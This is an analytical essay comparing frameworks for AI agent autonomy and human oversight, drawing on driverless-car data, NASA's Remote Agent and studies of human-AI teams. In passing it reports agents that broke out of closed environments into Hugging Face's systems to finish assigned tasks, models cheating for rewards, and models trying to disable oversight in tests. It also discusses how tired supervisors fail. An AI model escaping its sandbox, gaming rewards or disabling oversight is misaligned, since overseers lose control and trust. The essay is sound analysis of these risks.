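The case for partial autonomy was conditional from the start. Hugging Face's January article says only that semi-autonomous systems "may have benefits that outweigh risks", depending on their level of autonomy, the tasks they can do and how people control them. Keeping a person involved helps only if that person notices mistakes.

An early objection of this kind appeared in the online comments on the paper, where a reader posted a critique generated by DeepSeek's R1 model. According to the critique, people who monitor fast, complex decisions become tired and make errors. Another commenter replied that posting such plausible text showed the misplaced trust that the paper had warned about. Still, the point about tiredness was reasonable, and two of the paper's authors soon made it at greater length.

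In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, from August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. It produces plans, reasoning and search results faster than anyone can review them. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will follow its stated plan. After months of this, people may also lose the skills they would need to take over.

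Poor oversight can then make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals can produce agents that sound more confident, explain less and are even harder to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this loop as a possibility. Some of their evidence about tired users is self-reported, and they describe one study of brain activity as initial evidence, so the size of the problem is uncertain. But the problem seems real, because it matches what researchers found about pilots and plant operators decades earlier.

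If 10 in every 1,000 payments the agent attempts are forbidden, a payment clerk who catches nine in ten of them lets one through. If tiredness cuts the clerk's catch rate to three in ten, seven get through. That is still fewer than the ten that would get through without a clerk, but the managers think the figure is one, and they may have raised the payment limit because they trusted the check. Partial autonomy with a failing check can then do more harm than full autonomy with a low limit.

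Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend ways to improve oversight rather than abandoning it, including regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, and asking reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. In the clerk's case, a few fake forbidden payments each week would reveal the fall from nine in ten to three in ten before the company relied on the wrong figure. Each organisation can use measures like these to test the fourth premise for itself.

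The 2025 paper ends with a historical argument for human control. It says that in 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People found the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The article the paper cites has 1979 in its headline. Serious false alarms occurred in both years. A training scenario caused the one in November 1979, and a faulty computer chip caused one in June 1980.

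Neither computer system was an AI agent or wrote its own code. They only displayed information, which would put them at the bottom of the ladder, if they belonged there at all. The example is a good argument for having people check a warning before they launch nuclear weapons, but it provides little evidence about code-writing agents. It also shows that a system at the lowest level can contribute to a catastrophe if people are ready to act on what it displays. The officers could compare separate warning systems, while someone approving an agent's actions often has only the agent's own account of them.

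### A coding agent in a closed environment

Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent why a simulation runs slowly. The agent works in a closed environment, on a computer with no internet connection and no access to anyone else's files. It writes a short program to time each part of the simulation, runs it, reads the results and writes another. Before it changes the simulation itself, it shows the researcher the change and waits for approval. The researcher can stop it at any time.

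Mitchell and colleagues' table lists this agent as fully autonomous because it creates and runs new code. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the user's involvement, and would put it below their top level because it needs the researcher's approval. Mitchell and colleagues therefore oppose developing an agent that would be a fairly ordinary assistant on Feng and colleagues' ladder.

Mitchell and colleagues could answer that they object to agents whose code goes beyond limits set by the developer, and that a closed environment is such a limit. This would exempt the researcher's agent. But they would need to say which limits count, because every program runs within some limits. Otherwise the exemption could cover nearly all coding agents, and the ban would forbid very little.

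The guide in Hugging Face's *Agents* offers developers two kinds of agent, one of which writes its actions as snippets of Python code. That code can run in a secure, closed environment or directly on the developer's machine, which the guide calls potentially unsecure. Under the table's wording, both arrangements are fully autonomous, which would mean Hugging Face is helping people build what its own researchers say nobody should. For safety, the guide's distinction between places to run the code is more useful than the table's distinction between code-writing agents and the rest. The summer's break-outs show that developers also have to check that the closed environment is actually closed.

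Another example from Mitchell and colleagues raises the opposite problem. They describe a system that monitors a refrigerator, works out what is running low and buys more without the owner's knowledge. It could do this with a fixed list of functions, without writing new code, so it would rank below the top level. Yet its owner has handed over more control than the researcher has, and doesn't know when it is acting. If risk comes from ceding control, as they argue, their ladder puts these two systems in the wrong order.

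### Objectives that an AI sets for itself

In July 2025, Tosin Adewumi and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden published *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, which reaches a similar conclusion with a different ladder. The ladder's three levels come from a 1990 model of machine control. A Level 1 system achieves the objectives people set for it, a Level 2 system can adapt to changes in its environment, and a Level 3 system develops its own objectives. The paper defines fully autonomous AI as Level 3 AI without responsible human oversight.

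The agents that broke into Hugging Face show how much the two definitions differ. Fernández-Macías stresses that they had no goals of their own and broke out to do their assigned tasks. On his account they were at Level 2, because they adapted to obstacles while keeping the objective people had given them. An agent can therefore do serious damage without being fully autonomous in this sense. Adewumi and colleagues seem to accept this, since they treat the lack of oversight as more important than the level and write that autonomous weapons at Level 2 would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody responsibly oversaw them.

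They give 12 arguments. Several concern AI that works against people's intentions, for example by cheating to earn a reward or giving a misleading account of its reasoning. Others, such as those about bias, job losses and people trusting AI too readily, would apply to AI at any level of autonomy. They also cite OECD figures on AI incidents reported in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to more than 600 after February 2023. But that rise began a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, then a text chatbot, so it probably reflects growth in AI use and press coverage more than any increase in autonomy.

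Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. One is that developers can make AI friendly to people from the start. They reply that developers already try to, and that the usual training methods have side effects, including flattery and cheating for rewards. Another counterargument is that full autonomy is impossible because a rational AI would never change its final goal. They reply that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence, and cite tests in which AI models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. These tests show that models may resist control, but a model that does so to protect its goal is keeping that goal, which is nearly the opposite of changing it.

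Adewumi and colleagues expressly refuse to set a time limit on their objection to full autonomy, because some of their arguments don't depend on the state of the technology. One of these, which would apply even to a perfectly safe AI, concerns job losses. They think employers should keep people in oversight roles even where full automation would be possible and profitable, because this is humane and gives workers time to learn new skills.

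*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* takes the other approach. It calls the rush towards full autonomy "premature" and objects to fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings "at this stage of development". According to its subtitle, systems in which people and agents work together should "precede" AI autonomy. The paper criticises complete independence as a goal, but "premature" and "precede" suggest that the only problem is moving too fast. A reader could accept the whole argument and still expect full autonomy eventually. Adewumi and colleagues rule out that reading by refusing to put a time limit on their objection.

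### A verdict with conditions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are less absolute. Their paper, which cites the one by Mitchell and colleagues, adapts the SAE levels into six levels for AI agents. An A.0 system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates. At A.2, the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, the system still needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 system works independently in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system can perform all tasks without oversight or control.

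This adaptation changed the meaning of the top level. A car at SAE Level 5 needs no driver, but its owner can still choose the destination and a regulator can still order it off the road. An agent at A.5 has no oversight at all, which makes it much easier to object to than a car that can drive itself anywhere.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that full autonomy "is not a desirable goal" because the principal loses control. They make an exception for systems whose efficacy is wholly contained and whose capabilities are both robustly aligned and significantly limited. By efficacy they mean how much a system can affect its surroundings, which depends on what it can do and where it operates. A program that plays chess against itself on an isolated computer would probably meet all three conditions.

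The conditions are strict because a system must meet all three. Most agents that companies want to sell would fail the first, since customers usually want an agent to change something outside the computer it runs on, such as a bookings calendar or a warehouse's stock. A system that met all three would be fairly safe with or without supervision, so the verdict in effect allows full autonomy where little depends on it. That is close to Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion, but it is clear how the verdict applies to the researcher's coding agent. If the environment really is closed, the agent meets the first condition, and a developer can then ask about the other two.

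However, A.5 is defined by capability, or what a system "is able to" do without oversight, while the verdict is about permitted autonomy, since it concerns a principal who has lost control. A surgeon able to operate alone can still work with a supervisor in the room, and a company could keep watching and controlling an A.5 system that didn't need it. The verdict therefore applies to letting such a system run without oversight, which is a separate decision from building it.

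### Whether a ladder can be a warning

Mitchell and colleagues want people to use autonomy ladders more. The first of their three recommendations is the "widespread adoption of clear distinctions between levels of agent autonomy", to help developers and users understand what a system can do and what could go wrong. They think confusion about agents has come partly from scholars and advertisers who don't distinguish levels. An advertised "AI agent" could be a router or a system that writes its own code. It would also be hard to campaign against the top level if it had no name.

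Their January version nevertheless has a design that works against its message. It marks the levels with stars, from none for a simple processor to four for a fully autonomous agent, the system they most oppose. A skimming reader would take the four stars as praise, as in a hotel rating. The table is adapted from a guide to building software, where more stars simply meant more agency, and it keeps the stars even though it now serves as an ethical warning.

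Better symbols would help only up to a point. In rock climbing, a high difficulty grade discourages beginners from trying a route but attracts ambitious climbers. A warning about the top level might likewise attract a company that wants to impress investors.

A warning scale also has to rank more dangerous systems higher, and the refrigerator and the coding agent show that a scale of autonomy alone may not. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a method for scoring the risk of agents in business, scores autonomy and impact separately. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Impact runs from 1 to 10 according to the greatest harm a wrong output could cause. An agent that only looks up information can therefore score high on autonomy and low on impact. The two scores still overlap, because the example for an impact of 10 is an agent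 that can change a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Lack of confirmation is already part of the autonomy score, so the method partly counts it twice.

Some ladders attach duties to their levels, as the risk tiers of Liu and colleagues do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* lists for each rung which tools an agent may use, what evidence it must provide, which approvals it needs and what records people must keep. On the higher rungs, operators also need a tested way to undo the agent's changes. Managers can see from the list what extra work they would have to do before moving an agent up a rung, and may decide that the lower rung is good enough.

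## When taking the human out is defended

A manager who keeps an agent on a lower rung pays for someone's time, assuming that person will make the results better or at least safer. People who defend full autonomy for particular tasks dispute this, arguing that human involvement can itself cause wrong decisions and avoidable crashes. If they are right, human control needs to be justified task by task, just as full autonomy does in step 4.

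### Three meanings of "no human"

"No human" can mean that nobody performs the task, that nobody approves each action, or that nobody can stop the system. A modern lift has no attendant, and nobody approves each trip, but a caretaker can switch it off. A coding agent that writes a whole program but waits for permission to run each command is without a human only in the first sense. The third sense goes further than the second, because anyone who must approve each action can stop the system by refusing.

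Critics and defenders often use different senses of "removing people". The top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has no human oversight or control, so it removes people in the third sense. A driverless taxi removes them in the first sense and mostly in the second, so a good safety record for taxis doesn't answer Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The usual arguments for removing people also differ in how much removal they justify.

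| Argument | Nobody performs the task | Nobody approves each action | Nobody can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers make the results worse | Only if people also do the task worse | Yes | No |
| Approval has become a formality | No | Yes, unless someone can repair the check | No |
| The work is too fast or too far away | Yes | Yes | Partly, since an order may arrive too late |
| The work is dangerous | Yes, at the dangerous place | No | No |
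| Labour is expensive | Yes | Yes, since checking takes time | Hardly, since an off switch is cheap |

### When checkers make the results worse

A human check is useful only if the person can tell good work from bad. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI did a task separately and together. The paper compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

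Combining people and AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the experiments found both patterns using the same set-up. In sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

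A review is either fake or genuine, so a person who overrules the AI either corrects a mistake or introduces one. The fall in accuracy from 73% to 69% means that people introduced four more mistakes than they corrected per hundred reviews. In a task like this, a checker helps only if they are right in more than half of their disagreements with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at the task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine.

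Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that classified things or made predictions. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, which writes text or makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the update, and found 1,955 usable comparisons in 420 peer-reviewed papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

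The 2026 result has some weak points. Fewer than a tenth of the comparisons included the AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work. Both analyses also compare average performance, which is a more basic limitation for the argument about autonomy. If a reviewer reduced an agent's accuracy from 99% to 98% but once a year stopped a payment that would have bankrupted the firm, the firm would be right to keep the reviewer even though average accuracy fell.

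Both analyses also suggest a better use of people than checking everything. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 set, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 update found better results in experiments that divided the work, although this is a correlation and those experiments may differ in other ways. A hospital could let software measure tumours without human approval while doctors decide on treatment. That would remove people from the measuring in the second sense but keep them in all three senses for the rest of the work.

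### When approval is a formality

Even a checker who knows the subject may stop checking. Drivers of cars at SAE Level 2 have to supervise the system constantly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, writes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony wears down these drivers' attention and that many trust the technology too much. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe much the same problem among people who supervise AI agents.

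A defender of autonomy can argue that a human check without real scrutiny is worse than no check, because it makes it unclear who is responsible. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, the 2025 paper that calls full autonomy premature, lists clearer accountability as an advantage of keeping people involved, since a supervisor can often be "designated the responsible party". But a supervisor who has to approve several hundred requests a day gives the company someone to blame without making it much better at preventing mistakes. On this view, it would be more honest to drop the approvals and hold the company liable for what its agent does.

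This is a good argument against approvals that don't work, but it doesn't rule out making them work, for example by asking for fewer and planting errors to test the supervisor. It also gives no reason to remove the means of stopping an agent, which a tired supervisor may need more than an alert one.

### Too far away to ask

Some work leaves no time to consult a person. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, and the answer takes as long to come back. Bradshaw and colleagues give this delay as the reason NASA designed Remote Agent, software for controlling distant spacecraft, to work without people. A spacecraft that waited for instructions might respond too late to an urgent fault or miss an unexpected chance to observe something.

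NASA tested the Remote Agent software on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft between 17 and 21 May 1999. Operators gave it goals instead of detailed commands, and it planned the steps and dealt with faults itself. It controlled the spacecraft successfully for nearly a day and resolved a simulated instrument failure. Then it failed to shut down the engine when the team expected, as SpaceDaily reported at the time. The part of the software that issued commands had stopped.

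The spacecraft was in no danger, so the operators took their time. Rayman writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that they sent commands to learn more about the software's state before doing anything that might change it. They traced the failure to a bug that had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, according to *Remote agent experiment meets all objectives*, an account from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission. They then asked Remote Agent for a new plan and let it fly the spacecraft for six more hours. Together with the 29 hours of the first run, those six hours were enough to meet every objective of the test.

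During those hours, nobody flew the spacecraft or approved each command, but people could still intervene. *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, NASA's technical report, explains that the software could run at different levels of autonomy and that operators could send immediate commands if necessary. The test would probably have ended on its second day if they had not been able to reach the spacecraft. This famous example of taking people out of the loop is therefore also a good argument for letting them intervene.

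Distance makes it harder for people to take back control, because an order to stop takes as long to arrive as any other. Speed can do the same. Nobody can stop an airbag once a crash has begun, although its maker can recall the model afterwards. In such cases people have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting what the machine can do and testing it. Most office work isn't like this, since an invoice can usually wait an hour for someone's approval.

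### What driverless cars show

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence that a machine can do a dangerous everyday task better without a person. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, is the latest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal and covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel up to the end of January 2025. It compares the cars with human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. The cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower. None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common.

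An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found similar results across about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. At the time, companies had to report even tiny scrapes by automated cars, while human drivers often reported nothing, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The difference was larger in Phoenix (76%) than in San Francisco (35%). In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

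At the human rate, those 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes instead of 64. Anyone who thinks a person should drive as a matter of principle has to explain why that is worth about 140 more crashes. Defenders of full autonomy have no better argument, and the number of avoided crashes keeps growing with the mileage. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

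The injury figures make driverless cars look somewhat safer than they are, because a driverless taxi often has nobody in it to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates this effect from federal reports on several companies' cars. Among fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The study by Teoh and colleagues also can't show much about deaths, because Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles and human drivers would have had only about one over that distance.

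The results also apply only to one company's cars on certain roads. Both studies exclude freeways, where Waymo wasn't yet carrying passengers without a driver, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in new cities or for other companies. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for a comparison. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software also classed as Level 4, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, or roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. A system's level on the ladder is therefore a very poor guide to whether it is safe to remove the driver.

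These studies support removing people in the first sense. They support the second less directly, because they compare Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars under supervision. Waymo doesn't publish its supervised mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether an attentive supervisor would prevent some of the remaining crashes.

Even the first sense is less clear than the word "driverless" suggests. In the federal reports, Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, recorded a remote operator for its driverless cars. The reports don't distinguish between an operator who advises the car and one who steers it, and Jang points out that an operator who steers is arguably driving. Waymo records no operator, but it also uses remote assistance.

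Nothing in the crash data supports the third sense, and Cruise's history is evidence against it. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month, which it could do only because people still controlled the fleet.

### Dangerous and expensive work

The oldest reasons for automation are that work is tedious, dirty, dangerous or costly. Danger is a reason to move people away from the work, but they can often keep control from somewhere safe. The operator of a bomb-disposal robot, for example, can make every decision from a distance. Bradshaw and colleagues observed in 2013 that nearly all the most demanding uses of autonomous machines, including military drones, undersea vehicles and robots that inspect disaster sites, still depended on skilled people.

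Saving money is a more general argument for removing people, because it applies to supervisors as well as to the people who do the work. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a US Navy programme that assumed more capable machines would let large ships sail with smaller crews. They thought this short-sighted, because a machine that works well alone may still coordinate badly with the remaining crew. That objection is strong for a warship, where everyone's work depends on everyone else's, but weaker for a self-driving taxi or a program that sorts invoices, which can do most of their work alone.

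But saving on wages is a net benefit only if the savings exceed the losses from any additional mistakes, and those losses may fall on someone other than the company. If a lender's agent wrongly rejects an application, for example, the applicant bears most of the loss.

### Whether full autonomy is only premature

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* includes a formula for weighing these costs:

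U = V·S − C_h − C_e

Here U is the usefulness of the system, V is the value of a successful task, S is the share of tasks that succeed, C_h is the cost of human involvement, and C_e is the cost of errors. The best degree of human involvement, h*, is the one that makes U largest.

Suppose an agent processes invoices worth £10 each to the company, and a person can review each one for £1. With review, 99% of invoices are processed correctly. The table shows the average value per invoice for different agents and costs of error.

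| Agent's success rate alone | Cost of each error | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | £20 | £8.50 | £8.70 |
| 98% | £20 | £9.40 | £8.70 |
| 98% | £200 | £5.80 | £6.90 |

Human review of the agent's work is worth paying for until the agent improves. After that, the company does better without review, unless errors are expensive. The same agent can therefore need different amounts of supervision at two companies, or for two kinds of invoice at one company.

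The formula doesn't determine whether people help. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* assumes that human involvement raises the success rate and reduces the cost of errors, so that its only drawbacks are expense and delay. It concedes that poor feedback may temporarily lower the success rate, but argues that an agent without feedback would repeat its own biases. The assumption fails in the experiments with hotel reviews. If a reviewer makes the results worse, the company loses money on top of the £1 it pays per invoice for review, so the best amount of routine review is zero.

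The paper largely accepts what the word "premature" implies, that full autonomy may be right later. It predicts that h*, the best amount of human involvement, will "gradually decrease" as AI becomes more capable, which means moving up the ladder, and it describes its approach as a responsible path "toward increasingly autonomous systems". Yet the paper also says that people should measure progress by how well AI works with them, and that the most promising AI will enhance human abilities instead of taking over human roles. These positions are hard to combine, because if h* keeps falling, then by the paper's own formula the best systems will increasingly be those that need people least.

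Still, human involvement can fall without reaching zero. The formula treats it as a single amount, but its three senses have very different costs. Approving every invoice costs £1 each time, while keeping a way to shut the agent down costs very little until someone uses it. As agents improve, the best choice under the formula could therefore be to drop the approvals and keep the off switch indefinitely. If the paper had drawn this distinction, it could have accepted less routine supervision without accepting full autonomy in the third sense as the eventual goal.

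Whether full autonomy is still premature depends on the problems the paper described in June 2025. The first was that language models invent facts, which makes agents untrustworthy in fields such as medicine and finance. Models still make mistakes, but so do the people who would do the work instead. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI alone did significantly better than people alone on tasks that involved choosing between options, and about as well on tasks that involved creating something. Anyone who objects that AI is unreliable now has to show that it is less reliable than the available people at the task in question.

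The second problem was that agents handle complex or vague tasks badly. This is still true of longer tasks, though less so every few months. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they attempted without help. More capable agents can also do more damage when they misunderstand the limits of their instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, were skilled enough to do their assigned tasks by means that nobody had wanted.

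The third problem was legal. When an autonomous agent causes harm, the agent itself can't be responsible, and it may be unclear whether its developer or the company that deployed it is. Better models won't solve this, but legislators and courts could solve it for today's agents by deciding who has to pay.

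## Whether autonomy can be chosen for each deployment

The two main replies to the endpoint critique are that levels only describe systems and that developers can choose a level for each deployment. These replies are hard to combine. If "Level 4" describes what a system can do without help, nobody can choose it at deployment. It is a choice if it describes how much autonomy somebody has decided to allow, but then buyers can't use it to learn what the system can do. Both replies hold only if there are two scales, one for capability and one for permitted autonomy.

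Using one number for both capability and permissions also encourages people to expect permissions to rise with capability, though they don't naturally rise or fall. A bank that lets its cashiers pay out £500 without a manager's signature doesn't have to raise that limit later.

### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues, who proposed the five user roles in June 2025, make the fullest case that autonomy can be chosen for each deployment. They imagine a single agent whose model and tools stay fixed, which separates the developer's decision about autonomy from the agent's capability. The agent can operate a computer through the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The table shows how the same agent could handle this request at each level.

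| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on request, offers code completions | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | Edits the plan and the agent's work, takes over any task |
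| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but can't take over |
| 4. Approver | Chooses sources, data and methods, and stops only for things like passwords or approval of the report's format | Lists in advance which actions need approval, then approves or refuses them |
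| 5. Observer | Produces the finished report and works around any obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues think different levels suit different work. Level 1 suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and people who are trying to learn. Someone practising a language, for example, gains little from an agent that translates everything, even if it translates well. Level 4 suits work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for work that a user's intervention would make worse, and for closed environments where the agent's actions can't affect anything outside.

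Feng and colleagues' Level 5 is less extreme than the top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because the user keeps an emergency off-switch. But Feng and colleagues' lower levels don't guarantee human control, because they define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. If a chatbot asks a specialised medical agent for information, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. A Level 1 agent could therefore take all its instructions from another AI, with no person involved. Step 1 of the critique, that ladders order systems by how little people do, holds for this ladder only when the users are people.

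### A certificate with a maximum

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies, such as government agencies, non-profit organisations or companies, issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for changes.

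A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications in one environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool for changing a database, the certificate would lapse until the issuer had reviewed the agent again. Other developers, and even other agents, could read the certificate before working with the agent, which would help people who combine several agents. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might hardly communicate, making it difficult to steer or audit.

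The number on such a certificate is a limit, like the maximum number of people allowed in a lift. People don't consider a lift certified for eight incomplete because it can't carry twelve. Certificates would therefore give readers less reason to see Level 5 as the goal, though a company with a Level 5 certificate might still advertise it as an award.

Feng and colleagues also show why a lower level doesn't necessarily mean less danger. Some AI companies' safety policies treat an agent as riskier if it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own money. Suppose a Level 5 agent can do this alone, and a Level 4 agent only needs its user to click "approve". The two agents then pose about the same risk, because almost anyone can click a button.

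### How a better model changes the level

An issuer needs a way to measure an agent's level. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help and gets more involved in each round until the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold, T. In the example below, which uses invented scores, the developer sets T at 80% and tests the agent with its original model, then replaces the model with a better one and changes nothing else.

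| Round | What the user does | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 55% | 82% |
| 2 | Approves or refuses actions | 70% | Not needed |
| 3 | Also gives advice and preferences | 85% | Not needed |
| **Result** | | **Level 3** | **Level 5** |

With the original model, the agent fails when it works alone and when a user approves its actions, but passes once it can consult the user. The evaluators check the record of what the user did and classify the agent as Level 3. With the better model, the agent passes alone in the first round, so they classify it as Level 5, although nobody decided to give it more autonomy.

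This result conflicts with the claim that autonomy is independent of capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, but their test finds the least involvement the agent needs to succeed, which is mostly a measure of capability. The assigned level also depends on the threshold, T. If the developer had set T at 50%, the original agent would have been Level 5 from the start, and at 90% it would have been Level 2 at most.

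The test does detect some design choices. If the developer had programmed the agent to stop and wait for approval before every consequential action, it would get stuck in round 1 however good the model was, and would stay at Level 4 or below. The agent jumps to Level 5 only if it carries on when nobody answers. The claim of independence is therefore true of limits that developers build into the software, but not of a level that only reflects how often the model fails without help.

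For agents without such limits, any large enough improvement in the model would raise the agent's level. The assisted evaluation would then create the link between progress and autonomy that Feng and colleagues set out to break. They present the test only as an early idea and accept that capability can influence autonomy. Their certificates would also partly address this problem, because a new model would need a new certificate and the issuer could refuse to grant Level 5.

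Another way to avoid the problem is to examine the design directly. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent for its possible impact and built-in oversight, without running the agent. Switching to a better model would not change this score if the surrounding code stayed the same. Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a useful first step, but object that it misses what happens between the agent and its user. An evaluator could report both how much user involvement an agent seeks in normal use and how often it succeeds with that much involvement.

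### Separate scales for ability and permission

In July 2026, ExxonMobil researchers published *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method that gives each system one level for capability and another for permission. Capability ranges from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. The permission levels, A1 to A5, are nicknamed for the person's role: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

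Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which limits how much autonomy they can allow. A C3 system, for example, can't go above A3. Reviewers then choose a level within that limit based on the possible harm, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

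ExxonMobil has deployed two systems with one level less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do this unsupervised (C4), but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential actions (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but it only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a mistake in equipment size once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues describe such a gap as "a deliberate governance choice" rather than a deficiency.

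Their ceiling seems too strict for some simple systems. A spam filter is little more than a pattern-recognition model, so it would be C1 and could work only when a person calls it. Yet spam filters sort messages all day without anyone's approval, and few people would want to approve each decision. Feng and colleagues allow for this by saying that a fairly weak agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

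Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a scale for agency, meaning how much a system can see and change. At the lowest of its five levels, a model works only with the text people give it. At the third it can read outside sources but not alter them, and at the fifth it can do things that are hard to undo, such as making payments. They combine this scale with the five user roles. An agent that reads new laws all day and posts summaries for staff has high autonomy but limited agency. An agent that changes official records only when an official triggers each step has low autonomy but high agency. A ladder of autonomy alone would put the first agent far above the second, although the second could do more damage.

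Safin and Balta agree that lower autonomy is not a deficiency, but they call the combination of high autonomy and high agency "the theoretical high-value target", and one of their examples moves towards it. A public body used agents to classify incoming documents and email them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert confirm each email before it went out. Because the classifier became more accurate, they left this check out of the working version and sent only the uncertain cases to an expert. This was sensible, since anyone who receives the wrong document can report the mistake, but it moved the design from Level 4 to Level 5.

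Having two scales makes the decision visible, but people can still base it on capability. This fits the view of Morris and colleagues that capability unlocks levels of autonomy without determining them. How long a system stays at a lower level depends on why people put it there. ExxonMobil's reason for supervising data repairs will weaken as the system makes fewer mistakes and mistakes become easier to reverse. Its reason for caution about equipment in wells will weaken more slowly, because better advice makes errors rarer but no easier to undo. The language learner's reason won't weaken at all, because a better translator still doesn't give the learner practice. If a system is kept at a low level only because it makes mistakes, the critics are probably right that it will move up the ladder.

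### Permission beyond judgement

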